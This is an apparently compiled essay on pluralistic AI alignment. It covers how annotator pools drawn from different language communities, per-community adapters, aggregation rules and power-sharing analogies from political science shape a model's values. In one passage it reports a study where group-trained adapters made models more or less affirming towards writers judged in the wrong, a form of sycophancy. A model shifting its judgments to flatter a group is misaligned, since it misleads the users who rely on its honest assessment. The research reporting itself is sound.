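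Some apparent disagreement may not be real either. Suppose that in one population, half the annotators always prefer X and half always prefer Y, while in another, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Anonymous comparisons give a 50–50 split in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that better statistics cannot recover the difference from such data. Letting people answer "no preference" would reveal the indifference in this example. Recording who made each judgment, and asking the same people more than once, would show whether the disagreement lasts.

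D's biggest problem is that it is small. An algorithm that sorts a proportional pool of 100 annotators into three groups might well put D's three annotators with C's, since both communities favour X. This does little harm except on questions where D differs from every other community, such as the slur. Using more groups might separate D, but would leave very little data on it. *PAFO* (2026) corrects a reward model's bias towards the majority by training it further on each minority's judgments, but this requires labels showing which group each annotator belongs to.

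No algorithm can find a group whose members the developer never recruited, so developers still have to decide how to allocate recruitment across groups. They could ask annotators for their first language and use the answers to recruit widely and check the results, without giving any language a fixed weight in training.

### A separate model for each community

Another option is Lijphart's group autonomy, under which communities that disagree about schools can each run their own. Horowitz describes how Belgium responded to deadlock by moving more and more government to its regions and leaving less at the centre. The alignment counterpart is a steerable model, or a set of models, that gives each community the answers it prefers. In the four-community example, adapting the answer to the user's community raised the share of people who got their preferred response from 51% to 61%.

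The simplest technical route is an instruction telling the model whose views to reflect. A developer can also train a reward model for each community and use it to tune a separate language model. Storing many complete models is expensive, so researchers often train adapters, which are small sets of changes to a shared model. In the most common method, LoRA, the original weights $W_0$ stay fixed and training adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

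$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter contains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. *CuMA* (2026) keeps a pool of such adapters and mixes them according to a user's demographic profile. Modular Pluralism, which *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) summarises, combines a general model with specialised community models.

A community's adapter can learn from text in another language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model trained on English data with Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese data with Western norms. So translating a preference dataset into a community's language may not supply that community's values.

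In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every group gets its own adapter. They used four small language models and 13 overlapping American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group, they took the group's most common answers to opinion-survey questions and trained the model to prefer arguments for those answers. Within each category, such as politics, every group had the same amount of training data.

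Each group's adapter matched that group's opinions better than the original model had. On questions where groups differed, the models chose the target group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1%. But the gap between the best- and worst-served groups also widened, clearly for politics, gender and marital status. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more. Giving groups equal resources therefore did not produce equal results, although Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair.

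The adapters also changed behaviour that the training data did not directly cover. The team showed the models posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers became less affirming towards the writers in all four cases, and models trained on Democrats' answers became more affirming in three. A community that asks for a model with its opinions may also get changes it did not request. The groups were American and the team trained each adapter only once, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language communities.

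Separate adapters may not always be worth the trouble. *CoCoA* (2026) compared ten adapters, one per language setting, with a single adapter trained on all the data. The separate adapters cut a measure of cultural bias from 36.4 to 15.2. The single adapter cut it to 17.2, about 91% of that improvement. On a second measure, where 50 is balanced, the separate adapters scored 50.3 and the single adapter scored 56.2. These tests measure whether a model favours one culture's entities over another's. A single adapter would be less effective when communities want opposite answers to the same question.

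### What separate models leave unsettled

A community's model can affect people outside it. If A gets its own chatbot and its members enjoy the joke containing the slur, the chatbot may tell them the joke, and D has no say. Rules about weapons or fraud also have to cover every community's model, because anyone refused by one could try another. Communities would still have to agree on these rules or accept the developer's.

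Each version also needs its own safety testing. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stereotypes in stories that models wrote in ten languages. Roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so testing in English alone would miss many of them.

The system must also decide which version a person gets. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports a router that picked the right culture for more than 95% of inputs on most of its test tasks. But recognising the culture of a task is easier than knowing what the user wants. Someone from Kolkata who asks in English about ageing parents may want an answer that takes Bengali family life for granted, or may be trying to get away from that life. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tests the related problem of choosing a reply language for queries that mix Korean and English, where the best choice depends on the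 user as well as the wording.

Basing the choice on the query's language may change little. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the values that models expressed in English and Chinese and found no significant difference for most models on most dimensions.

Matching people to the right community can still assign them values they don't hold. Yao and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked separately about their own values and what they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture was also nearly as large as the average difference between cultures (0.306 and 0.354 on the same scale).

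When AI models simulated members of these cultures, their answers were generally closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values. In Singapore, the simulated answers fitted the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as the Eurasians. A community model built from simulations could therefore enforce a stereotype, especially for the smallest groups. Real survey data can lead to the same problem if training keeps only each group's most common answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. D's own model would then give X to the 10% of D who prefer Y.

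Personalisation avoids this by adapting to individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 60% of people hold the majority preference on each of these, and the three preferences are independent, only about 22% are in the majority on all three. But personal models need evidence about each user, and new users still get a default that someone chose for everyone.

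### Standards that come before representation

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should settle certain standards before asking whose preferences to represent. In their view, a model should aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean respect for predictable rules that apply to everyone, without assuming that every statute is just. Under these standards, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, even if users would like the result.

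Opponents of fixed community shares mainly argue that representing communities faithfully can reproduce harmful preferences. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. The second figure is weaker evidence, since people can believe that bribery works without approving of it.

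Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan allow a lot of pluralism. A model may adapt its language, its manners and its advice on questions such as individual freedom against family obligation. They call it incompetent to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age. Both X and Y would therefore be acceptable, and the communities would still need a way to choose between them. The floor might not exclude the slur either, because a joke can be insulting without being false, dishonest or illegal.

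Pluralists can reply that they already accept limits. Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap allows developers to exclude hateful or unreasonable responses, so part of the dispute is over whether limits or representation should come first. A more serious objection is that the floor comes from a Western tradition, and that calling it objective hides who chose it. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give belongs to a tradition. They answer that claims can be checked against facts and advice against its results, but views on gender roles have no such external test.

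That answer works best for accuracy. Competence depends on which results count, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that one could judge educational advice by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. Where people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off, so communities still have to settle it.

Pluralists can also object that people have more reason to accept standards they helped to choose. Kazeev and Phan respond that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that preference training represents only the people the annotation budget happened to cover. They propose publishing the floor with the reasons for it and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. The developer would then have to decide whose challenges can change the floor, and whether an objection from D alone is enough.

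## Do preferences follow language lines, and does the makeup of the pool change the model?

The dispute over places, weights and vetoes matters mainly if communities want different things. If 70% of A and 72% of D preferred X, X would win under proportional weights, equal weights and almost any others, and D would gain little from a larger share. Surveys of values mostly find much smaller differences between groups than the four-community example has. But the differences vary by region, and training can turn a small one into a large one.

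### Variation between groups and within them

*Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) used surveys from 76 countries to measure how closely people's values follow ethnic lines. Ethnic identity helped predict people's answers, but answers varied far more within ethnic groups than between them.

Desmet and colleagues describe their method and give detailed figures in a 2015 working paper. They took hundreds of questions about religion, family, work and politics from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. In each country, they sorted people by ethnicity or language, whichever more closely matched standard lists of the country's groups. They used the language spoken at home in Zambia, for example, and ethnicity in Venezuela, where everyone surveyed spoke Spanish.

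Their main measure comes from population genetics. For each question it is

$$F_{ST} = \frac{T - W}{T}$$

where *T* is the chance that two people picked at random from the whole country give different answers. *W* is the same chance for two people from the same group, averaged over the groups by population. The result is 0 if every group answers alike.

For the question about ageing parents, *T* is 50.0% and *W* is 45.7%, so the measure is 0.087. Even with 40% of A and 90% of D preferring X, more than nine-tenths of the variation lies within the communities. In real data, the share between groups is lower still. On average, 1.2% of the variation in values lay between a country's ethnic or language groups and 98.8% within them. When Desmet and colleagues treated whole countries as the groups, the share between groups was 7.4%. Even in India, where ethnicity and values overlapped most, the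 share between ethnic groups was below 7.4%.

A figure of 1.2% can still reflect differences that a developer would care about. If two equally large communities are evenly split overall, it means about 55.5% of one and 44.5% of the other prefer X. The measure also weights groups by size, so small groups barely affect it. A community with 3% of the population could differ from everyone else by 32 percentage points on an evenly split question and still produce only 1.2%. The average is therefore good evidence about large communities but weak evidence about a small one like D.

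The measure can also understate the difference between groups when a question has many answers. Suppose one group splits evenly between answers *a* and *b*, and an equally large group splits evenly between *c* and *d*. Nobody in one group agrees with anybody in the other, but the measure is only 0.33. Desmet and colleagues checked their results with an index that avoids this problem, and the two measures ranked countries almost identically.

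They also tested whether ethnicity helped to predict answers after accounting for age, sex, education and income. It helped for 43% of questions, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The share was 67% in South Asia, 63% in East Asia and 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 31% in Western Europe and 17% in Latin America. A developer could therefore ignore ethnic and language groups more safely in Brazil than in India. The predictions were still poor, since age, sex, education and income explained 2.7% of the variation in answers and adding ethnicity raised this to only 4.1%.

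*The Cultural Divide*, by Desmet and Wacziarg, compared Americans' survey answers from 1972 to 2016, grouping people in 11 ways, including by religion, ethnic origin, income and region. The variation between groups was extremely small.

Small differences can still have large effects in politics. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, report that ethnic diversity alone had no effect on civil conflict. Conflict was more likely where values differed along ethnic lines, and a one-standard-deviation rise in that overlap increased the probability of conflict by 17%.

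Reward training can magnify small differences too. In the two equal communities, 55.5% and 44.5% of people prefer X. A balanced pool would be evenly split, but a pool drawn 90% from the first community would show 54.4% support for X. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, and a starting model that gives X and Y equally often, training on that second pool would produce a model that gives X in 85% of answers. The makeup of the pool matters most on close questions like this one, since the same imbalance would hardly matter if both communities favoured X by a wide margin.

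### How well demographics predict annotators' judgments

The World Values Survey covers topics such as religion and marriage, but not preferences about chatbot replies. Studies of annotators are more directly relevant, and their results are mixed.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined who labels tweets as sexist. Compared with white annotators, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of applying the label, and Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about an 85% chance and a Latino annotator about 32%. Annotators from Africa were much less likely than others to apply the label, so a quota for Black annotators could produce very different data depending on whether the developer recruited them in Africa or elsewhere. Gender and age made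 no significant difference, and the content of the tweet mattered more than anything about the annotator.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity was a consistent source of polarized judgments in all but one of its datasets. The effect was strongest in DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where ethnicity contributed more to polarization than any other trait. Safety is also where developers are most likely to want a single policy for everyone.

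By contrast, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. The 550 raters read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, with ten people judging each scenario. Similar rates do not prove that the groups agreed, because two groups could each choose the assertive action half the time and still disagree about every scenario.

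Demographic labels are also a poor substitute for asking people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who trained a Llama model on descriptions of annotators along with the text they had rated. It predicted ratings better than models given only the text, but the improvement did not come from the demographic information.

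All these studies group people by traits such as ethnicity, region or nationality, which are at best rough guides to first language. The studies suggest that developers should expect groups to disagree more about what is offensive or unsafe than about everyday choices, and should measure these differences for the communities in question.

### What people in five countries preferred

In a survey run alongside Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked people directly about chatbot responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and picked a favourite from four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three by hand, two at opposite ends of a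 value dimension and one balanced between them.

Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and family authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues scored each chosen response 0, 0.5 or 1 based on its position on the dimension, then averaged each person's scores.

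Scores were similar across the five countries. In each, they centred on the balanced response, but many people fell towards each end of both dimensions. The similarity is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel chose these dimensions for their power to explain differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the everyday, non-political prompts explain it. A country's position on religion or abortion may not predict well how its people want a chatbot to plan a holiday.

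Some of the spread within countries is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An average American's score on each dimension would therefore be based on fewer than three choices, and even random choices would have produced scores spread around the middle. The survey measures each country as a whole more reliably than it measures any one person.

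The excluded choices differ by country in a way the scores don't show. People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. Professional translators prepared the versions in other languages, so bad grammar is unlikely to explain the gap. The style or viewpoint of Llama's usual answers seems to suit Americans better than Indians, even on everyday requests.

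Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models. GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed by comparing it with the balanced response, and its judgments agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time on a test set. In English, almost all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model tested. They did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, since more than half of American choices went to one model's default.

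The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values, although Indian participants scored much like everyone else. A model's values can apparently change with the language even when its users' scores differ little.

### When all the responses are alike

Annotators can choose only between the responses they see. If all four answers about ageing parents start from the user's own wishes, people in D can pick the one with the best tone but cannot show that they would rather read about family duty. Recruiting 500 people from D instead of 60 would measure their taste in tone more precisely. Neither equal weights nor a veto would help, because the answer they want isn't among the options.

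Developers usually create the options by running a model several times with some randomness in word choice. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that reflected survival values. At 15%, a traditional answer would be available in about 75 of 500 judgments from D. More randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording without necessarily varying the values.

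To fix this, they had one model write all four responses together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. Without recruiting anyone else, D's 500 judgments would now include about 300 with a traditional option, four times as many as before.

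The team tested whether this changed what a model could learn. They built three versions of the data from PRISM's opening prompts, using repeated samples from Llama 3.3 in one, PRISM's original responses from 21 models in another, and Llama's deliberately varied responses in the third. For each of the four values, such as traditional or self-expressive, a GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best reflected it. They then trained two Llama models to favour those responses and compared them with the same models before this training.

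With either kind of ordinary response, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. With the varied responses, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. One model told to vary its answers was therefore more useful than 21 models answering independently. The varied responses helped even with secular-rational and self-expressive values, which ordinary responses already tended to express. A model learns little about a value from choices between responses that all express it.

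The preferences in this experiment came from an AI judge that applied one value consistently. Real people's preferences mix values with tastes in length and style, so they would provide a weaker signal. The same judge also scored the trained models. This makes the comparison between datasets fair, but the win rates are weak evidence of how satisfied a real community would be.

Asking the model for variety also limits the options to alternatives it can produce. It can probably write a traditional answer in general terms, but it may not phrase one as people in D would. In an exploratory study before the survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each country to write the responses they would have liked. A developer could add such answers to the options, which would give D some influence over what annotators compare as well as over which response wins. A developer could also sample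 a model in several languages and translate the results, since some models' responses changed in Hindi.

### Values and command of a language

Recruiting speakers of many languages would be worthwhile even if all communities had the same values, because only fluent speakers can judge how well an answer is written in their language. Welsh speakers can mark down an answer that is ungrammatical or reads like a word-for-word translation from English, whatever they think about religion or family. An English-speaking majority cannot outvote them, because only people who read Welsh can compare the responses. A developer needs enough Welsh annotators to check one another's work, but their share of the whole pool does not matter.

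*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) measured competence and opinions separately. It compared versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open models from 2023, before and after alignment. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English.

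Before alignment, the models' accuracy was low for every dialect and differed by about one percentage point between them. Alignment raised accuracy for every dialect but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points. Training one Mistral model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. The preference training that followed changed accuracy much less. A more varied annotator pool would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap unless the developers had also varied the example answers.

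Reading comprehension often improved in languages other than English, even though the developers had mainly aimed at English. About 13% of the examples used to train one model, Tülu 2, were in other languages. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and all four of the final chat models became worse at answering questions in Bengali. This is a problem of missing data, which can harm Bengali speakers even if they share other people's values.

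Safety training can also reduce a model's helpfulness more for some users than for others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions that lacked their safety behaviour. They asked harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and counted how often an AI judge found the version without safety behaviour more helpful. Comparing two versions in the same language separates the effect of safety training from a model's general weakness in that language.

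Safety training usually made answers to harmless questions lose more helpfulness in other languages than in English. In many of those languages, it also improved safety less. In Chinese, the models gained about as much safety as in English, but most lost more helpfulness. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss, because the models did answer but gave less practical detail and a narrower range of information. One model, Qwen3, appeared to lose little in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there.

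GPT-4o translated the questions and GPT-5-mini judged the answers, so the main results depend on machine translation and an AI's helpfulness ratings. The pattern is still a reason to have fluent speakers check safety training in each language, because a team that reads only English answers could conclude that the training had little downside for its users.

### Changing whose feedback trains the model

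Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' opinions with answers to 245 survey questions asked in each of seven countries. After alignment, every model they tested had moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was no similar shift relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia.

Arguments about who annotates often start from this result, but it cannot settle them, because three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, and the models differed in many other ways. A reward model's biases also don't always carry over to the language model trained with it. The reward model for Starling, one of the four, rated almost every other country more negatively than the United States, but Starling itself did not seem to pick up this bias.

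A larger study, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), had less clear-cut results. It tested how accurately models could predict World Values Survey answers in 59 countries. It measured equality by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their average, so a lower number means more equal accuracy. For example, a model with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would score 0.05. A model that was equally bad everywhere would also score well, so the study reported average accuracy as well.

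Jian and colleagues tested whether models could predict people's values. The models predicted answers from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality, though data from human annotators generally preserved accuracy better than data from AI annotators. Further training on text in a given language made predictions for its speakers more accurate, but some languages gained more than others. Predicting people's values is different from serving those people well, but the results are still a reason not to assume that adding preference data always makes a model more representative.

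*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. They all rated the same responses to questions about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping and other qualities, so differences between raters could not come from differences in topic. The study reports trade-offs involving safety, inclusivity and the models' behaviour. However, because it covered only two countries and used only English and German, it could not easily separate the effect of speaking German from that of living in Germany.

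A test for language communities would need people who share a country but not a first language, such as Hindi and Tamil speakers in India. Both groups would judge the same pairs of responses, carefully translated. The developer would then train copies of one model on different mixtures of their judgments, repeating each training run to rule out chance. Each mixture would contain the same number of judgments, so that adding Tamil speakers would change the makeup of the dataset but not its size. New people from both communities would compare the resulting models.

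### Changing how groups are combined

Experiments on decision rules are easier to run because researchers can reuse the same judgments. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four rules. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server, an arrangement that could suit a community that wants to control its own judgments. The server can combine scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ from *N* groups with

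$$\frac{1}{a}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a r_i}\right)$$

As *a* approaches zero, this becomes the average. Very large negative values of *a* give the lowest score, and very large positive values give the highest. If two groups score an answer 0.9 and 0.5, the server can report anything from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on *a*. The team also tried an adaptive rule that gives more influence to groups the model has served badly so far.

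The data came from 2,554 questions in the Pew Research Center's international surveys, with each country treated as a group. A small Google model, Gemma 2B, had to predict or rank the answers that a typical group would give. The rules nearly tied on several measures. The table shows one of the clearer differences, from a ranking task that rewarded the model for putting answers in the right positions. Higher is better in every column.

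| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which had the best average and the best fairness index. But the worst-served country did slightly better under the plain average, and it did worst under the lowest-score rule, which was meant to protect it. The fairness index can also make large gaps look small. If a model scored 0.99 for one country and 0.81 for another, the index would still be about 0.99.

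Broad agreement among the countries would explain the small differences between rules, and the team acknowledges that these survey questions may be relatively easy to reconcile. The scores also came from small models that predicted each country's answers, and no people judged the results. The experiment shows how the rules behave under mild disagreement, but a question that set D against A could produce much larger differences between them.

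Brodkey and colleagues used a measure called *groupwise distortion*, which makes such conflicts easier to see. As in the coffee experiment, it divides a group's satisfaction under its best fixed mix of responses by the group's satisfaction under the model. A lower ratio is better. The next table shows the ratio for the question about ageing parents, with satisfaction counted as the share of people who get the response they prefer.

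| What the model does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives Y | 1.00 | 1.08 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Always gives X | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives X half the time | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Gives X 73% of the time | 1.32 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| Adapts to the user's community | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model must treat everyone alike, giving X 73% of the time minimizes the highest distortion. Training for the worst-off group led to X half the time, because that rule depends only on how satisfied each group is. Distortion also depends on how satisfied each group could have been. D's members agree with one another, so they have more to lose than A's members, who are divided whatever the model does.

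Brodkey and colleagues proved a limit on distortion for every group on a list chosen in advance. It assumes that each person makes one comparison, that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With enough data, distortion falls to at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}$$

where *b* measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. If *b* is 1, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. If *b* is 4, they do so 98% of the time, but the limit rises to 2.07. More reliable choices give a weaker guarantee because they hide how strongly people feel. A person who slightly prefers X and one who desperately wants it both choose X almost every time.

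The results were better than these limits suggest. In the coffee experiment, with *b* at 4, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.09 under the new method and 1.27 under Nash learning. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas with different ages, education and tastes in writing, and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" When choices followed the ratings exactly, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.07 under the new method and 1.36 under Nash learning. The same algorithm without group information scored 1.35, so almost all the improvement came from adapting to groups.

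Neither experiment involved language communities. The researchers also chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average in a sample set aside for that purpose, so the method had differences to use. They proved that distortion for a group can approach 1 when nearly everyone in it shares a favourite response, but that knowing who belongs to a group cannot improve the worst-case guarantee if membership doesn't predict what people like. Adding first language to the list would therefore help only where it predicts preferences, which is more likely for questions about family duty in India than for a choice between four coffees.

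## How power-sharing performed across countries

Some countries have used ethnic quotas, vetoes and inclusion thresholds for decades. Political scientists have judged these rules mainly by whether fighting stopped, whether elections became or stayed free, and whether minorities felt fairly treated. The large comparative studies have not tested whether laws and budgets matched what each group wanted, which is closer to what an annotator pool is for. A developer can therefore learn more from these studies about how communities respond to a guaranteed share than about whether that share gets them the results they prefer.

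### Counting published findings

A review of 373 English-language articles on power-sharing, published between 1969 and 2018, found that 229 reported positive effects, 45 negative effects and 19 a mixture. Another 78 reported no effects, but most of those were about why countries adopt power-sharing rather than its effects. Of the 293 articles that reported an effect, 78% reported a positive one.

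The 78% is a share of articles, so it doesn't measure how often power-sharing works. Of the articles in the review, 245 studied a single country and only 27 compared a large number. Northern Ireland features in 81 articles and Bosnia in 47, but the Comoros, which has some of the strongest ethnic guarantees in the world, features in one. A researcher who studies one country with power-sharing also cannot directly see what would have happened without it.

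The articles did not agree on what counts as success either. A positive effect could be a ceasefire in one article and free elections in another. Only 99 articles offered an empirical measure of power-sharing. The review left out books, and it warns that journals may favour positive results. The articles disagree even about a single country. Some credit Lebanon's system with keeping the peace, while others blame it for stalemate and political patronage.

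### Scoring constitutions

*The two faces of power-sharing* (Juon and Bochsler, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of corporate and liberal rules. It covers 138 countries between 1945 and 2016, all with at least 5% of the population outside the largest ethnic group.

A minority that expects to lose every election has little reason to accept elections, so a guaranteed place in government can make democracy safer for it. But under corporate rules, a group that the constitution doesn't name has to change the constitution to be included, and leaders who hold their posts by quota face less competition. Juon and Bochsler therefore expected liberal rules to do more for democracy than corporate ones.

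For each ethnic group, the researchers coded constitutional rules on joint government, seats in parliament and vetoes, but not group autonomy. Quotas and vetoes for named groups raised a country's corporate score. Proportional elections, low thresholds for entering government and supermajority requirements raised its liberal score. Rules based on regions could count as either corporate or liberal. If regional borders follow ethnic settlement, a seat for each region works much like an ethnic quota. Nigeria's states cut across its main ethnic groups, so its rule that a president needs votes in many states counts mostly as liberal.

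A country's score is the average for its minorities, weighted by their size, and runs from 0 to 1. In the four-community example, the three minorities make up 40% of the population, and D is 3%. If the constitution gave D every guarantee and B and C none, the country would score 0.075. If it gave every guarantee to B alone, the country would score 0.625. The results therefore depend mostly on how countries treat their larger minorities.

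These are some of the scores.

| Country and period | Corporate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1993–2016 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 1995–2016 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Burundi, 2004–2016 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Lebanon, 1945–2016 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Switzerland, 1999–2016 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Nigeria, 1999–2016 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.45 |
| Iraq, 2005–2009 | 0 | 0.78–0.79 |
| South Africa, 1993–1995 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.74–0.75 |

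Power-sharing rules can remain in a constitution after a country stops following them. Cyprus scores 0.90 for corporate rules from 1960 to 2016, although its power-sharing arrangements have not operated since 1964. Juon and Bochsler report that their scores generally match political practice, but Cyprus is a clear exception.

Because supermajorities count as liberal, the comparison is between vetoes for named groups and blocking power that any large enough minority can use, not between vetoes and proportional representation. That blocking power may be useless to a very small group. If the four communities voted as blocs under a two-thirds rule, A would need the support of B or C to pass anything. D's support would never matter, because A and D together have only 63%.

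### Democracy under the two kinds of rule

Juon and Bochsler measured democracy in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One used data on elections, such as whether several parties could run and whether the government harassed the opposition. The other was an adjusted version of Polity, a long-running index of political regimes. They built the election measure because indices such as Polity give some credit for checks on the executive, which power-sharing often brings by design.

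In simplified form, their model is

$$y_{i,t}=a_i+b_C\,C_{i,t-1}+b_L\,L_{i,t-1}+\text{controls}+e_{i,t}$$

where *y* is the level of democracy in country *i* and year *t*, *C* and *L* are the previous year's corporate and liberal scores, and *e* is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The controls include income, fuel exports, recent conflict, UN peacekeeping and the level of democracy in the region. The term $a_i$ is a *country fixed effect*, a separate constant for each country. It absorbs everything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial past, so the model compares Belgium with Belgium in other years and not with Lebanon.

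When Juon and Bochsler combined all power-sharing rules in one score, more power-sharing went with more democracy, with coefficients of 0.519 for elections and 0.543 for Polity. When they scored liberal and corporate rules separately, only liberal rules had positive coefficients. These were 0.985 for elections and 0.818 for Polity, so a rise of 0.1 in the liberal score went with a rise of about 0.10 in the election measure and 0.08 in Polity. The coefficients for corporate rules were −0.339 for elections and −0.089 for Polity, and the Polity coefficient was not statistically significant.

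Few countries move far along either scale, so a coefficient near 1 makes the effect sound larger than it is in practice. The estimates describe small changes much better than they describe a jump from no power-sharing to the maximum.

Belgium shows that a country with a strongly corporate system can be a stable democracy, despite the negative average. Its corporate score is one of the highest in the data. It was already a democracy when it adopted its main group guarantees in 1970, and it remained one as they grew stronger. In a model that compares each country with itself over time, Belgium is a case where corporate rules increased and democracy barely changed.

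Lebanon, which Juon and Bochsler use to illustrate the drawbacks of corporate rules, affects the corporate estimate even less. Its corporate score moved by only 0.05 in seven decades, so the model has almost no change from which to estimate an effect. Their account of Lebanon's weak democracy relies on a separate case study, in which the effect of the quotas is hard to isolate because Syria's army overshadowed Lebanese politics from 1975 to 2005.

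### How well the results hold up

Juon and Bochsler repeated the analysis with scores from two, five and ten years earlier, and the results hardly changed. Leaving out proportional elections, which one-party states seldom hold, made little difference either. But when they looked at changes in democracy instead of its level, the negative effect of corporate rules was no longer significant, while the positive effect of liberal rules remained.

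A harder problem is that countries choose their own rules. *Consociational Power-Sharing Performance* (McCulloch, 2020) observes that groups seek corporate guarantees when they feel insecure. If insecure groups in unstable countries are the ones that get quotas, a simple comparison could make the quotas appear to cause trouble that was already there. Juon and Bochsler acknowledge that this could make corporate rules look worse than they are.

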